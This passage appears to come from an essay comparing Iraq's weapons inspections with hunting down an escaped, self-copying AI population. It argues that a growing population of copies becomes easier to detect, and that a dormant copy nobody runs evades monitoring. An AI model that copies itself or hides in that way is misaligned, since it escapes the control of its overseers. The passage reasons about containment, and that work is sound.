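The Amorim panel wanted to move Iraq's unresolved questions into long-term monitoring. This may work better for a growing AI population than for old shells, because copies become easier to find as they spread, while a buried shell can stay unnoticed for decades. In the invented example of weekly doubling, one survivor would become 32 copies in five weeks, and repeating the search would then be very likely to find at least one. Investigators could provisionally claim that the population is gone and strengthen that claim each time a later search found nothing.

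Responders would have to detect the growth before it became dangerous, so they would need to keep their access to networks and records after the emergency seemed to be over. Governments lost that kind of access to Iraq when the inspectors left in 1998. Monitoring would be weakest for a copy that nobody was running, because it would give no sign of growth. Even five years without such signs would be little evidence of whether someone still had the file.
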